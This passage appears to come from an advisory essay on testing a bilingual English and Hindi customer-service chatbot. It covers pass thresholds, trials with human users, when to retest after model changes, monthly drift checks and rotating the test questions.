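The firm should decide what counts as good enough before it sees these numbers. If it requires the lower end of the interval to be above 85%, English passes with an interval of about 88% to 94%, and Hindi fails with 80% to 88%. It could then launch in English and keep people answering in Hindi while it investigates the errors.

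A test with a good result can still miss rare but serious mistakes. An error that affects one question in 200 has a 22% chance of not appearing in the 300 questions, and asking the same questions five times does little to reduce that chance. Someone should therefore read a sample of real conversations after the launch.

The Oxford trial shows why the firm also needs a trial with people. It could give 40 speakers of each language a situation, such as a pressure cooker that won't seal, let them ask in their own words, and check whether they end up knowing what to do. If 80% of the 40 succeed, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. That is too wide to detect small differences but narrow enough to detect a drop anywhere near the size of the one at Oxford.

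#### When to test again

The firm should run the full test before customers see any change that it makes or hears about in advance, including a new model or snapshot, a different reasoning setting, new instructions, or a new way of finding documents. Where OpenAI offers a snapshot, the firm should use it so that it can compare the old and new snapshots on the same questions. But it shouldn't count on keeping the old one for long. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months.

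The firm also needs a routine check for unannounced changes. Once a month it asks all 300 questions once in each language and compares the score with the average from the full test. Because the questions are the same, chance can change the score only through variation between runs. At 80% accuracy that variation would rarely move the score by more than 2.3 points, so a fall of three points or more should trigger the full test. With two languages and twelve checks a year, chance alone should trigger it less than once in five years.

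An overall score can stay the same while accuracy on different types of questions changes. If a chatbot goes from 95% on "yes" questions and 75% on "no" questions to 75% and 95%, it still averages 85%, but customers who ask whether they can return an opened box may start getting the wrong answer. The monthly check should list results separately for "yes" questions, "no" questions and questions without an answer. These groups are small, so a change in one group's score is a reason to read the replies before drawing a conclusion.

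As the firm's staff adjust the chatbot's instructions to fix the failures they see, the score on these 300 questions will rise faster than the quality of the service. Replacing 60 of the questions every three months with recent ones from customers keeps the score representative of that quality. The new questions have no earlier score to compare with, so the firm should run the old and new questions together once before it retires the old ones.
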